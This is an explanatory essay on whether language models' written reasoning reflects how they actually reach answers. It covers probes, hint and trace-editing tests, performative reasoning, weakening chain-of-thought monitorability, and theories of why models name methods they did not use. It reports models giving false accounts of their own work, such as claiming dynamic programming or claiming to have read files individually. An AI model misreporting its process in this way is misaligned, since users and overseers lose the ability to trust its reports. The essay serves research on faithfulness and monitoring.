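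Changing the carries was harder than reading them. In 2417 + 1325, the ones add up to 12 and send a carry to the tens, and the sum is 3742. If a researcher could switch off that carry and nothing else, the model should answer 3732. Dalton tried to produce changes of this kind in three ways:

- Pushing the activations along the direction that the probe had found had no more effect than pushing them in random directions.
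- A method called distributed alignment search learned which part of an activation to swap between two problems. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the fine-tuned version and 12.5% for the final one, which is one pair and eight pairs.
- Patching the activations of the eight tokens before the relevant column never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs.

The probe found a trace of the carry in Olmo-3, but changing what it found had no measurable effect on the answer, so a successful probe is not enough to confirm a claim like "I carried the 1". Olmo-3 may still use carries. Dalton points out that the model may spread the information over many tokens and layers, or that the interventions may have been in the wrong place. The original numbers were also still in the prompt, so the model could in principle have worked out the carry again.

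### Carries on the page

Dalton had more success with the written steps. One experiment blocked the network's attention to one part of a trace at a time and measured how much its later predictions changed. Blocking statements that used a carry had a larger effect on the preference-trained and final versions than on the fine-tuned one. Blocking headings or repetitions of the problem had little effect on any of them. Written carries therefore mattered more after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone, but much of the increase came before reinforcement learning began. The versions also differed less for borrowing in subtraction.

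In a second experiment, the model continued the trace itself while Dalton hid part of what it had already written. Hiding the statement that applied a carry did little more damage than hiding a random statement, perhaps because the line before it often gave the same carry. Hiding both lines changed the relevant digit in the final version's answers significantly more often than hiding a random pair of lines. But it also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry can't explain all of the damage.

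The clearest evidence comes from ten problems that the fine-tuned version got wrong when it reasoned in writing. Both the fine-tuned and final versions solved all ten when they answered directly. Dalton then gave each version the faulty reasoning up to just before the final answer. The fine-tuned version repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the final version repeated it seven times. The faulty reasoning clearly affected the answers, even though neither version needed written reasoning to solve the problems. But the text may already have contained the wrong total, and Dalton leaves open whether the models calculated from the steps or just copied a result.

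Written reasoning helped only modestly overall. On problems that the final version finished both with and without written steps, its accuracy rose from 86.9% without them to 93.1% with them. This gain was larger than the fine-tuned version's, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. Dalton studied only one family of models and left traces that never ended out of the main analysis.

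### Before the answer and after it

The Haiku and Olmo-3 results are compatible because the text came at different points relative to the answer. Haiku explained its method after it had written 95, so the explanation played no part in producing that answer. Olmo-3 wrote its carries before its answer, so the network could use them to produce it.

The same sentence can therefore be false in one response and true in another. Suppose Haiku had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9" and then 95. If it had used the written 1 to get the 9, "I carried the 1" would accurately describe its method. It might still have found 6 + 9 with the same internal feature as before, but that wouldn't make the claim false, because people who carry also know 6 + 9 from memory.

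However, a step that a model writes before its answer may not help produce that answer. Haiku wrote 0.8 before its final answer to the cosine problem, but the user's hint had determined both. To confirm a claimed method, a researcher needs to know both what produced the written step and whether the answer depended on it.

The same standard would apply to the knapsack with items A, B and C. If a model claims dynamic programming and answers 48, a probe might find the value 24 for the cell f(2, 5) in its activations. That would be some evidence for the claim, but a stronger test would be to change the 24 to 4 and see whether the answer falls to 30, as it should under the recurrence. Even searching for such a value would be slow with attribution graphs. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding the graph for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and a model's reasoning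 can run to thousands of words.

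## How do researchers test whether the written steps produced the answer?

In an *intervention test*, a researcher changes the question or part of the trace and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. In other tests, researchers stop a model partway through its trace to see whether it already has an answer, or look for reasoning that can't be right. Like most tests of written reasoning, these don't involve the network's activations.

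Researchers designed many of these tests to check whether a trace omits something that influenced the answer. A false method claim instead describes a process that did not occur. A test that detects omissions well can therefore miss a model that packs items greedily but says it used dynamic programming.

### Two definitions and a two-step calculation

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small networks from scratch to write chains of arithmetic such as this one:

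2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap around, so 18 − 19 gives 96 instead of −1. Each chain has a problem, one written step and an answer.

Their *consistency-based* definition compares the model's chain with the correct one. Let e₂ and e₃ be the correct step and answer for a problem e₁, and let e₂′ and e₃′ be what the model writes. The reasoning is faithful if, for every problem:

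e₂′ = e₂ and e₃′ = e₃

For the *intervention-based* definition, a researcher overwrites the step and looks at the answer that follows. Let f₂(e₂) be the correct result of whatever step is now on the page, and f(e₁) the correct result of the original problem. A model can then behave in two extreme ways:

stepwise reasoning: answer = f₂(e₂), whatever the problem was

skip-step reasoning: answer = f(e₁), whatever the written step is

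A model is perfectly faithful in this sense if it reasons stepwise and also writes the correct step when nobody interferes.

Suppose two models write the chain above, so both pass the consistency check. A researcher then changes the 18 to 50 and lets each model continue from "2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19".

| Model | Answer after 18 − 19 | Answer after 50 − 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 96 | 31 |
| Skip-step | 96 | 96 |

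The skip-step model gets its answer directly from the problem, without using the step it wrote. It satisfies the first definition but not the second, and nobody could distinguish the two models by reading their original chains.

A faithful model gets the original problem wrong after the edit. A careful model might instead correct the false step, 2 × 9 = 50, and answer 96. The networks in this study couldn't write such a correction, but a language model can, so a fair test has to allow for it.

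Both definitions also count an arithmetic slip as a failure. Suppose a model always gets a result one too low when it subtracts. It would write 95 for the original chain and 30 for the edited one, so it would fail both definitions, even though the change from 95 to 30 is good evidence that it used the written step. To separate false method claims from execution errors, a researcher has to check what the answer depends on as well as whether it is right.

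### Planting a hint

In a hint test, a researcher adds a hint to the prompt that could influence the model's answer, then checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these features changed models' answers but did not appear in the written reasoning.

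The hint experiment in *Lie to Me* shows how such a test works:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint toward a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors it.
3. The hint counts as an influence only if the model changes its answer to the hinted option.
4. For those cases, a classifier judges whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

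The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Young tested 12 models with the six types of hint used in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young's main classifier gave an average rate of 69.7% across the 12 models, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 35.5% for a hint about the model's own supposed earlier answer and 79.4% for a hint described as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key.

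R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit, the classifier used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed. A faithfulness rate from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact hints.

The test also becomes less useful when models ignore hints, since it counts only the answers that change. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an Anthropic report saying that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, which made the company's tests less informative. The post argues that the approach still mostly works.

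Researchers must also decide how to score cases where the cue doesn't change the answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that these make up 67–76% of cases and criticizes earlier research for automatically counting them as faithful, even though many models fail to mention the cue in these cases too. Leaving out the cue is weaker evidence of a hidden influence when the answer stays the same, because the cue may have had no effect worth reporting.

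The main limitation of hint tests for method claims is that they only detect omitted influences. Suppose a user says that a professor got 30 for the knapsack with items A, B and C. The model writes, "The professor says 30. I ran dynamic programming and also got 30," but its steps follow a greedy algorithm. A keyword check would pass this trace because it mentions the professor, even though the claim about dynamic programming is false. If the user gives no hint, a hint test has nothing to detect.

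A hint test can expose a false claim when the model's trace attributes an answer to a calculation but the answer came from the hint. If a model answers 48 without a hint and 30 with a hint suggesting 30, a table ending in 30 in the second trace probably isn't the full explanation. A single case could be an arithmetic slip, but that becomes hard to believe if the tables end in the hinted answers across many problems.

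### Editing the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues took the more direct approach of cutting Claude models' traces short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the text. Their main finding, as Young summarizes it, was that how much the answers depended on the trace varied substantially from task to task.

In *RFEval*, Han and colleagues placed a complete argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning trace, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. OpenAI's o3 wrote the argument for each problem, including a subtle flaw that led to a particular wrong answer. Another model screened every argument, and graduate students reviewed a sample. The researchers compared the result with a run without the argument and kept only cases in which the argument supported a different conclusion from the model's own.

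A model's reasoning on a problem counted as faithful if it met three conditions:

- In the normal run, the reasoning and the answer supported the same conclusion, or the text identified a specific reason for changing it.
- The same was true of the run with the planted argument.
- The planted argument changed the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

Suppose the planted text gives 30 as the best knapsack load because item A has the highest value per unit of weight. The model fails the second condition if it continues to support 30 but then answers 48 without explanation. Changing the answer is acceptable if the model points out that a high ratio doesn't guarantee the best load.

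However, the third condition, as written, seems to penalize a model for checking its work if it immediately rejects the planted argument and returns to its original conclusion. This problem probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because Han and colleagues attribute those mainly to inconsistency between the parts of an output. Mathematics and code had the most failures, while law and paper review had fewer.

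Researchers also can't run this test properly on most commercial models, some of which use signatures to detect changes to a trace. When Han and colleagues put the argument in an ordinary message instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said.

Researchers can learn different things about a method claim depending on which part of the trace they edit. In the greedy knapsack trace from earlier, the model packs A and writes that 4 units of capacity remain. If a researcher changes the 4 to 5 and the model then packs B and answers 54, the answer depends on the written steps. The trace passes the test even though the model mislabels those steps as dynamic programming.

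A researcher could instead edit the name of the method. If the first line were changed to "I'll use a greedy rule" and the model still wrote the same steps, the name would have had no effect on the procedure. The name would then be poor evidence of what follows, and a reader would have to identify the method from the steps. This result would not prove that the original name was false, since a model might fill in a correct table under either name.

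### Mistakes that nobody planted

Tests that use hints or planted arguments put models in unusual situations, so they don't measure how often models misreport their reasoning in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for cases that occur without hints or planted arguments.

In one test, researchers ask a model to make the same comparison in both directions. For example, they ask whether one river is longer than another and then, in a separate conversation, whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers yes both times, with a reasonable-sounding argument each time, has contradicted itself. If it consistently does this for a certain kind of question, something other than the facts in its arguments is probably determining its answers.

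Arcuschin and colleagues also studied difficult competition mathematics, including problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Models sometimes made an illogical leap to an answer and presented the answer as rigorously proved. The researchers call these leaps "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", and they are the closest of these findings to a false claim of method.

Suppose a user asks a model for the sum of the first n odd numbers. The model works out the first four sums as 1, 4, 9 and 16, then writes, "By induction, the sum is n²." The formula is right, but a proof by induction must show that if the formula holds for one value of n, it also holds for the next. The model never attempts that step, and the method it writes down is spotting a pattern in four cases.

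Extending a pattern can also give a wrong answer. Joining every pair of points on a circle with a straight line divides the circle into regions. One to five points give at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Extending the pattern gives 32 for six points, but the correct maximum is 31. The six-point case is therefore a separating instance for extending the pattern and proving a formula, as the knapsack with capacity 10 is for the greedy rule and dynamic programming.

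A checker can find a shortcut of this kind with only the trace and enough mathematics to recognize what is missing. This is the most direct test discussed here for a process that the model claims but did not carry out on the page. The checker must still use judgment to distinguish a false method claim, such as skipping the inductive step and claiming a proof, from an execution error, such as attempting the step and getting the algebra wrong. The checker also can't tell from the trace whether the model got the answer from the pattern or from memory of a published solution.

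### Stopping a model partway through

If a model has settled on its answer before it writes the steps, the steps can't be how it found that answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They tried to predict each model's final answer from partial traces in three ways:

- They trained a probe on the activations. A simple linear probe on single tokens did little better than chance, so they used one that combines information from many tokens.
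- They cut off the trace and made the model choose an option immediately.
- They gave the partial trace to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which option the text had settled on, if any.

The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall across many subjects, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that need several steps of reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, long before Gemini could predict which option the model would choose. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning, because the model writes as if it were still working out an answer that it is already confident about. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually.

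The researchers measured the difference between how quickly the probe and Gemini gained accuracy as the trace got longer. A difference near 0 means that the text and the activations revealed the answer at about the same pace.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that harder questions elicit genuine reasoning. R1's results fit that conclusion very well, but GPT-OSS's difference fell by only about half on those questions, so much of its reasoning there may also have been performative.

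Expressions of doubt were more informative. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also found large changes in the model's confidence, so phrases like "wait, let me reconsider" are less likely to be only a habit of style. But the results were mixed on whether individual expressions of doubt coincided with changes in confidence.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. They measured the probability of each possible answer after every step. A model typically moved from temporary guesses to a stable, high-confidence answer, often in a single step and well before the trace ended. The steps after this "commitment boundary" left the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at the boundary shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible effect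 on performance.

Written reasoning can accurately describe a step even if the model's answer was fixed before that step. A student who guesses an answer and then checks it has still done a check, even if it changes nothing. So if the model's answer was already fixed as C, "I verified the result" could still be true, but "I compared all the options and that led me to C" would be false.

In the knapsack example, a researcher could stop a model right after it writes "I'll use dynamic programming" and ask for the best value. If the model answered correctly on many separating instances, it could not have found those answers by writing out the table. The test would not identify the method it did use, which might have been a form of dynamic programming inside the network. A model that can answer without the table might also still rely on it when allowed to continue.

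### Steps that a model needs

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, disagrees with people who conclude from these findings that traces are useless for monitoring models. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it accepts that developers can't take everything in a trace at face value, but asks whether traces contain enough information to monitor models in practice. METR suggests thinking of a trace as a scratchpad that helps a model remember intermediate results and plan. Like a person's rough notes, a trace can reveal a lot about a calculation even if it is incomplete.

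To test whether the written steps produced the answer, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. Only some of the clues were simple enough to use without written reasoning. According to METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used the clue.

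Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion that summer. According to *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), a post on related work at METR, they found that traces are more faithful when a model needs them to complete its task. In a LessWrong discussion of Chen and colleagues' paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, one contributor reasons similarly that using an obvious hint takes very little hidden computation, so the low rates in hint tests may not apply to problems that need a long series of steps. Boppana and colleagues' results for R1 support this view, since its trace and activations progressed together on the harder questions.

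This argument is strong for the written steps but much weaker for the name of the method. If a model can't fill in a 33-cell table without writing it down, the numbers it writes have to be ones it can use. In the greedy knapsack trace, the model might need to write every weight and remaining capacity to reach 30. But the phrase "dynamic programming" contains no intermediate result. It may influence what the model writes next, but the greedy steps work just as well without it. A trace can therefore be necessary for the answer and still name the wrong method.

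The argument also covers fewer tasks as models improve. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that newer models can solve harder mathematics problems than earlier ones without writing out any steps. The full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some of the properties are weakening faster than the institute expected.

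A month earlier, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied possible causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models reason better without a written trace when the underlying pre-trained model is better at predicting text, and that some changes to the network's design also improve this ability. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

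A model that can solve a problem without written steps may still use them when it writes them. Olmo-3 often repeated the wrong answer from faulty written reasoning on addition problems that it could solve directly. So the 2026 findings don't show that current models' written steps have no effect on their answers. But a problem's difficulty is becoming a less reliable sign that a model needed the steps, so researchers have to test whether the model can solve that problem without them.

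### When measures disagree

Two measures of faithfulness can give very different results for the same traces. Young used two classifiers on the hint tests. One was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

For the hint about a professor, the phrase search and panel gave a faithfulness rate of 97.3%, the highest of the five types of written hint, while Sonnet gave 53.9%, the second lowest. A trace that contains "The professor thinks it's B, but let me work it out" and then arrives at B would probably pass the phrase search. Sonnet could reasonably reject it because it contains no statement that the hint affected the answer. The classifiers also rank the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first out of 12 with the phrase search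 and panel but seventh with Sonnet, which ranks DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale first.

A related problem is that an automated detector can work well on one dataset and barely beat guessing on another. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on traces that already had faithfulness labels. They used balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing scores about 0.5. For the model Qwen3, a detector that makes the model answer early scored 0.722 on the TruthfulQA dataset but only 0.537 on BonaFide. Info Gain, a detector that uses the model's output probabilities, scored 0.545 on TruthfulQA and 0.742 on BonaFide.

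Measurements inside the network can also give conflicting results. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after a trace. The overlap was generally high, a possible sign that the trace reflects how the model reaches its answer. The paper then tested the shared features by removing them and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. When overlap was above the median, the fall was also above the median in 54% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if the two measures were unrelated. Some of the shared features that mattered most to the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

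## Why would a model name a method it did not use?

A full explanation of a false method claim must cover both why the model named one method and why it followed another. There are at least five plausible causes, and most explain only one of the two. The evidence comes from small experiments, often on networks far simpler than a commercial model, and none of these experiments traces a particular false claim back to the training that produced it.

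### Learning to explain and learning to compute

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations but had to learn to do arithmetic directly. Next-token training can teach both skills without tying the explanation to the computation that produced the answer. It trains the network to predict 95 after "36 + 59 =", and to predict a sentence about carrying the 1 after a question about how someone got 95, because that is what people write.

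The school method is also awkward for a model that answers immediately. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) points out that people add from right to left, but a language model writes from left to right, so it needs the carries before it writes the first digit. The "Clock" that Kantamneni and Tegmark found is one way around this. But small networks can learn to carry, so writing from left to right makes the school method harder, not impossible.

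Something similar could happen with the knapsack problem. People who write about exact solutions to it usually mention dynamic programming, so the phrase is a likely continuation of such a problem. A model could easily be good at predicting the phrase but bad at carrying out the method, because the phrase is only a few tokens and the method requires a long series of correct calculations.

Anthropic offers its suggestion only as a possibility, but researchers can test it. If the suggestion is right, a model's explanation should follow what people usually write about a task, even when the model's internal method changes. Researchers could train two copies of a model to add in different ways and ask each how it adds. If each copy described its own method correctly, that would count strongly against the suggestion. The suggestion also doesn't explain why OpenAI's o1 made many more false claims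 than o1-preview in the factoring test, since both presumably learned from similar human text.

### When the grader cannot see the work

Halstead and Westover attribute those false claims to *deliberative alignment*, OpenAI's training method for its o-series models. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on examples of reasoning about its Model Spec, a set of written rules for how models should behave. The model then attempts tasks, and a separate network, the reward model, scores its responses without seeing the reasoning traces. Their argument goes as follows:

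1. A user asks for a particular method. The model reaches an answer in some other way and has to respond soon.
2. It can start again, admit that it used another method, or claim that it used the one requested.
3. The reward model can't tell a false claim from a true one, because it can't see the trace.
4. If everything else is equal, it gives the highest score to a response that appears to follow the instructions.
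5. Training therefore makes false claims more likely.

Everything else is not always equal. If the answer is wrong, the reward model will probably be more lenient toward a response that admits some doubt. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point with a claim of compliance and 0.6 with an admission, while a wrong answer earns 0 with the claim and 0.3 with the admission. If p is the probability that the answer is right:

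expected reward for claiming = p

expected reward for admitting = 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.3p

With these invented scores, falsely claiming dynamic programming scores higher on average than admitting the greedy method whenever p is above 3/7, or about 43%. The ratio rule found the best load for 75.3% of the random knapsacks discussed earlier. On those problems, a model that packed greedily would average about 0.75 points if it claimed dynamic programming and 0.53 if it admitted using the greedy method. On separating instances, where the greedy answer is always wrong, the false claim would score lower than the admission.

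This fits one of the factoring results, in which o3-mini made more false claims when a comment in the code implied that the number was prime. The comment probably made it more confident in its answer. Halstead and Westover also predicted that more training of this kind would produce more false claims. They then learned that OpenAI had left the reinforcement learning stage out of o1-preview's training, and o1 did make more false claims than o1-preview. But they acknowledge that o1 may have had other additional training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that stage.

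Halstead and Westover also consider whether the models misunderstood the rules. The Model Spec's instruction not to lie had the same rank as a user's request, and a later instruction of that rank could override it, so a model might read the factoring request as permission to pretend. They argue that if confusion were the cause, a more capable model trained on the same rules should make fewer false claims. The result for o1 was the opposite, though a more capable model might also be better at finding the loophole.

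A model has a reason to name a rigorous method it did not use if its grader prefers responses that claim one. R1-Zero's reward gave the model no such reason, though it also did not penalize a false label.

### Shin's theorem about rewards

Shin tries to prove that false claims are inevitable when the reward depends only on text. Let y be the text a model writes, b what it does, R the reward and U how useful the result is to the user. The theorem makes three assumptions:

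- U depends on b. The proof also allows U to depend on the text, as long as the behavior still matters.
- R depends only on y.
- For every model that earns the maximum reward, b varies even when y stays the same.

The conclusion is that, on average, models claim to follow instructions more often than they do:

average(verbal compliance − actual compliance) > 0

If the same text can accompany different behavior, and the difference matters to the user, a reward based only on the text cannot measure usefulness. Some texts that earn the maximum reward will accompany better behavior than others, so a model could choose the better behavior and be more useful without earning a higher reward.

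But the existence of a better model with the same reward doesn't prove that training will produce a worse one. Suppose two models always write "I will read each file individually", but only one of them ever does so, and it does so every time. Both earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push training toward either one. Shin reaches the conclusion by adding that training favors a shortcut, which is the point in dispute. Much of the rest of the argument depends on the assumption that behavior always varies, which rules out a model that always does what it wrote.

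The theorem does support the weaker conclusion that a text-only reward offers no protection against false claims. Explaining why false claims occur also requires a reason for the model to prefer the shortcut, perhaps that a batch call takes one action while reading 50 files takes 50. In one experiment, Shin varied whether the batch tool was honest or deceptive and found no detectable effect on how often models used it, so the models probably weren't choosing it for its accuracy. In a small pilot, Shin also fine-tuned two small models, which then chose the right tool more often but did not complete the whole task more often. However, none of the experiments varied the reward. A better test would train two copies of a model, one with a reward that includes the tool log and one without. If both misreported their actions equally often, the text-only reward would probably not be the cause.

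### Learning from faulty examples

The small networks that Wang and colleagues trained on chains of arithmetic learned to ignore their own written steps when the steps in the training data were unreliable. The researchers corrupted some examples by replacing a number in the problem or the written step, but they left the original answer in place. For instance, they could replace the correct 18 with 50:

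2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96

The answer in this example follows from the problem but not from the written step. A network trained on enough such examples can predict answers more accurately by ignoring the step and working from the problem.

In one run, Wang and colleagues corrupted about 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps. The network first learned the format and then calculated its answers from the written steps. Later it went through a mixed phase, in which it became very uncertain whenever the problem and the step disagreed. By the end of training, it calculated its answers directly from the problem. When the researchers corrupted 10% of both the problems and the steps, the network stayed in the mixed phase. They interpret this phase as an early form of self-checking, because the network had to detect the disagreement to become uncertain.

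For each level of noise in the problems, the networks used the written steps until the noise in the steps passed a threshold, and then skipping rose sharply. With no noise at all, the networks still used the steps, although either way of calculating would have fit the training data perfectly. Wang and colleagues think this is because a step needs only one operation and the whole problem needs two. To test this, they gave networks problems with three operations, which made skipping harder, and these networks began to skip only at higher levels of noise.

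They also report more skipping when the problem offered a shortcut, such as multiplication by 0. I don't find this result very informative, because their test changes the written step and checks whether the answer stays the same. Anything times 0 is 0, so even a network that used the step correctly would appear to ignore it.

Real training data contains similar faults. A worked solution on a website can have a typo in the middle and the right answer at the end. Method names could be unreliable in the same way. If many training examples mention dynamic programming but then pack items greedily, a model could learn that the name is a poor predictor of the steps that follow. Wang and colleagues did not test this, since their networks had no names for methods. They also did not use reinforcement learning. If language models trained on carefully corrected solutions skipped steps just as often,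 noise would be a much less likely cause.

### Exact methods take more tokens

A model may also take shortcuts because the exact method needs more text. Tomlinson and colleagues study how much text is needed with a simplified description of a language model called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. It divides the text at any point into an earlier and a later part. To produce the next token, the model can use all of the later part, but only a summary of *a* bits and up to *b* individual tokens from the earlier part. These limits stay fixed as the input grows.

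Suppose the model must decide whether most of 30 bits are ones, and its summary of the first 20 has 3 bits. The summary has only eight possible values, but the first 20 bits can contain 0 to 20 ones, so at least two of these 21 counts must share a summary. If counts of 9 and 12 share a summary, and the last ten bits contain five ones, the totals are 14 and 17. Only 17 is a majority, but the model receives the same summary in both cases.

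The individual tokens could still help the model tell the cases apart. In the full proof, the researchers construct inputs in which the model always attends to tokens that are the same in both cases. They extend this to written reasoning by giving the model the same information at every step, so that it writes the same trace and the same answer for both inputs. This works if the trace is short enough relative to the input, so the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of bits. The researchers prove similar bounds for finding matching numbers in a list and for deciding whether a route exists through a network.

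Some hard problems can be solved with a trace that grows more slowly. If each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to read, the model needs only one token per jump, however long the list is.

None of these bounds is for the knapsack problem, but Tomlinson and colleagues mention a more general limit that covers it: unless P = NP, no reasoning trace of polynomial length can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem. This limit still applies to dynamic programming, because a full table for n items and a capacity of C has n(C + 1) cells, and adding one digit to the capacity makes the table about ten times as large. A greedy pass calculates n ratios and checks at most n times whether an item fits, whatever the capacity.

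| Items | Capacity | Cells in a full table | Ratios and checks in a greedy pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 33 | 6 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,020 | 40 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,020 | 40 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,100 | 200 |

The greedy method also has to sort the ratios, which takes at most about 70 comparisons for 20 items. At 15 tokens per cell, the table for 20 items and a capacity of 100 would take about 30,000 tokens.

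Tight limits on the length of visible reasoning reduce accuracy. When Tomlinson and colleagues restricted GPT-5.2 to 50 or 100 words, it became less accurate at the matching and route problems as they got larger. With 200 words, it was almost always right even on the largest ones.

But the amount of text a method requires can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-R1 often used up its limit of about 10,000 tokens searching for a better solution when a greedy pass would have been far shorter. GPT-5.2 sometimes skipped a count of only 25 bits, which would have taken very little text. Length might explain why a model that has announced dynamic programming doesn't carry it out, but it doesn't explain why the model names that method, since "a greedy rule" is no longer than "dynamic programming".

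### Some procedures are easier to learn

Next-token training may also suit some procedures better than others, even when they all guarantee the right answer. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, trained small networks to find the cheapest path through a graph whose points were arranged in layers. Each training example contained a graph, a reasoning trace and the answer. The traces listed partial paths and their costs, and the researchers controlled the order in which they explored the graph:

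chance of exploring a connection next ∝ exp(−η × layer)

At η = +5, a connection one layer deeper was about 148 times less likely to come next, so the trace finished each layer before starting another. This is dynamic programming, and it took 33 steps on average. At η = −5, the trace followed one path as deep as possible, then went back to try others. This depth-first search took 58 steps, because it often revised a path after finding a better way to reach a point on it. At η = 0, the order was random and the average was 43 steps.

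All three kinds of trace always led to an optimal path. With the same number of training tokens, the networks that learned from depth-first traces did best on new graphs, even though they were trained on about a third fewer examples. The dynamic programming networks came next, followed by those that learned from random-order traces. The difference between the depth-first and dynamic programming networks was even larger when both were trained on the same number of graphs.

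Longer traces alone did not produce this advantage. When Alberghi and colleagues repeated every dynamic programming step, which made the traces longer than the depth-first ones, accuracy fell slightly. They think depth-first traces are easier to learn because each step usually continues the one before it. Networks trained on depth-first traces were indeed more confident in their next-token predictions.

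The networks trained on random-order traces are the most relevant to method claims because they drifted toward a different way of exploring the graph from the one they had learned from. When they always chose the most probable token, they wrote 62 steps on average, much closer to the depth-first average of 58 than to the 43 in their training examples. If a language model drifted like this after writing "I'll use dynamic programming", its claim could become false.

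Other research suggests that the form of training affects which procedures a model can learn. According to the University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, models trained with standard fine-tuning multiplied four-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time because they did not learn to store and retrieve intermediate results.

But these findings do not yet explain a greedy trace labeled "dynamic programming". Alberghi and colleagues compared exact methods with each other in an artificial language and did not train any networks on greedy traces. A more direct test would be to train a model on equal numbers of greedy and dynamic programming traces, all labeled "dynamic programming", and check which procedure it follows on new problems. If it followed both equally often, ease of learning would be a weak explanation for the greedy steps.

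### Lying, indifference or confabulation

Halstead and Westover describe the false claims in the factoring test as lies, which would mean that the models knew the truth and meant to mislead. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from "bullshit", in which the speaker doesn't care whether a statement is true. Anthropic uses Frankfurt's term for Haiku's claim that it had calculated a cosine. Shin applies the term to models' reports of their own actions and chose the name BS-Bench with it in mind. Shin points out that a model can be accurate about the world and still misreport what it did. For example, it could correctly list every error in 50 files but falsely claim to have opened them one by one.

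In confabulation, the speaker sincerely gives a false account because the true one isn't available. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People were sometimes unaware of something that had influenced them, or that it had affected their response. They explained their responses using general ideas about what would be a plausible cause. For instance, a shopper might pick a jar because it was at eye level and sincerely explain that the ingredients looked better.

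Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined which mental processes people can't report, and a reanalysis of a related study found that people had some access to the causes of their judgments. The critics thought it more useful to ask when people have such access, which is a good question to ask about models too. A model that can still read its trace has a record of its written steps. But Haiku had no written working to consult when it explained how it had added 36 and 59, and it gave the explanation a person would probably give. This looks more like confabulation than lying, although calling a language model "sincere" may not mean much.

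The best evidence for a lie would be a trace in which the model notes that it skipped the steps and then decides to tell the user otherwise. The summary of o3-mini's reasoning came close. The case would be stronger if the model made fewer false claims after learning that someone would check the log, since that would suggest it was considering the risk of detection. Even an apparent confession isn't conclusive, because a trace may not accurately describe what the model did, and a summary may not match the trace.

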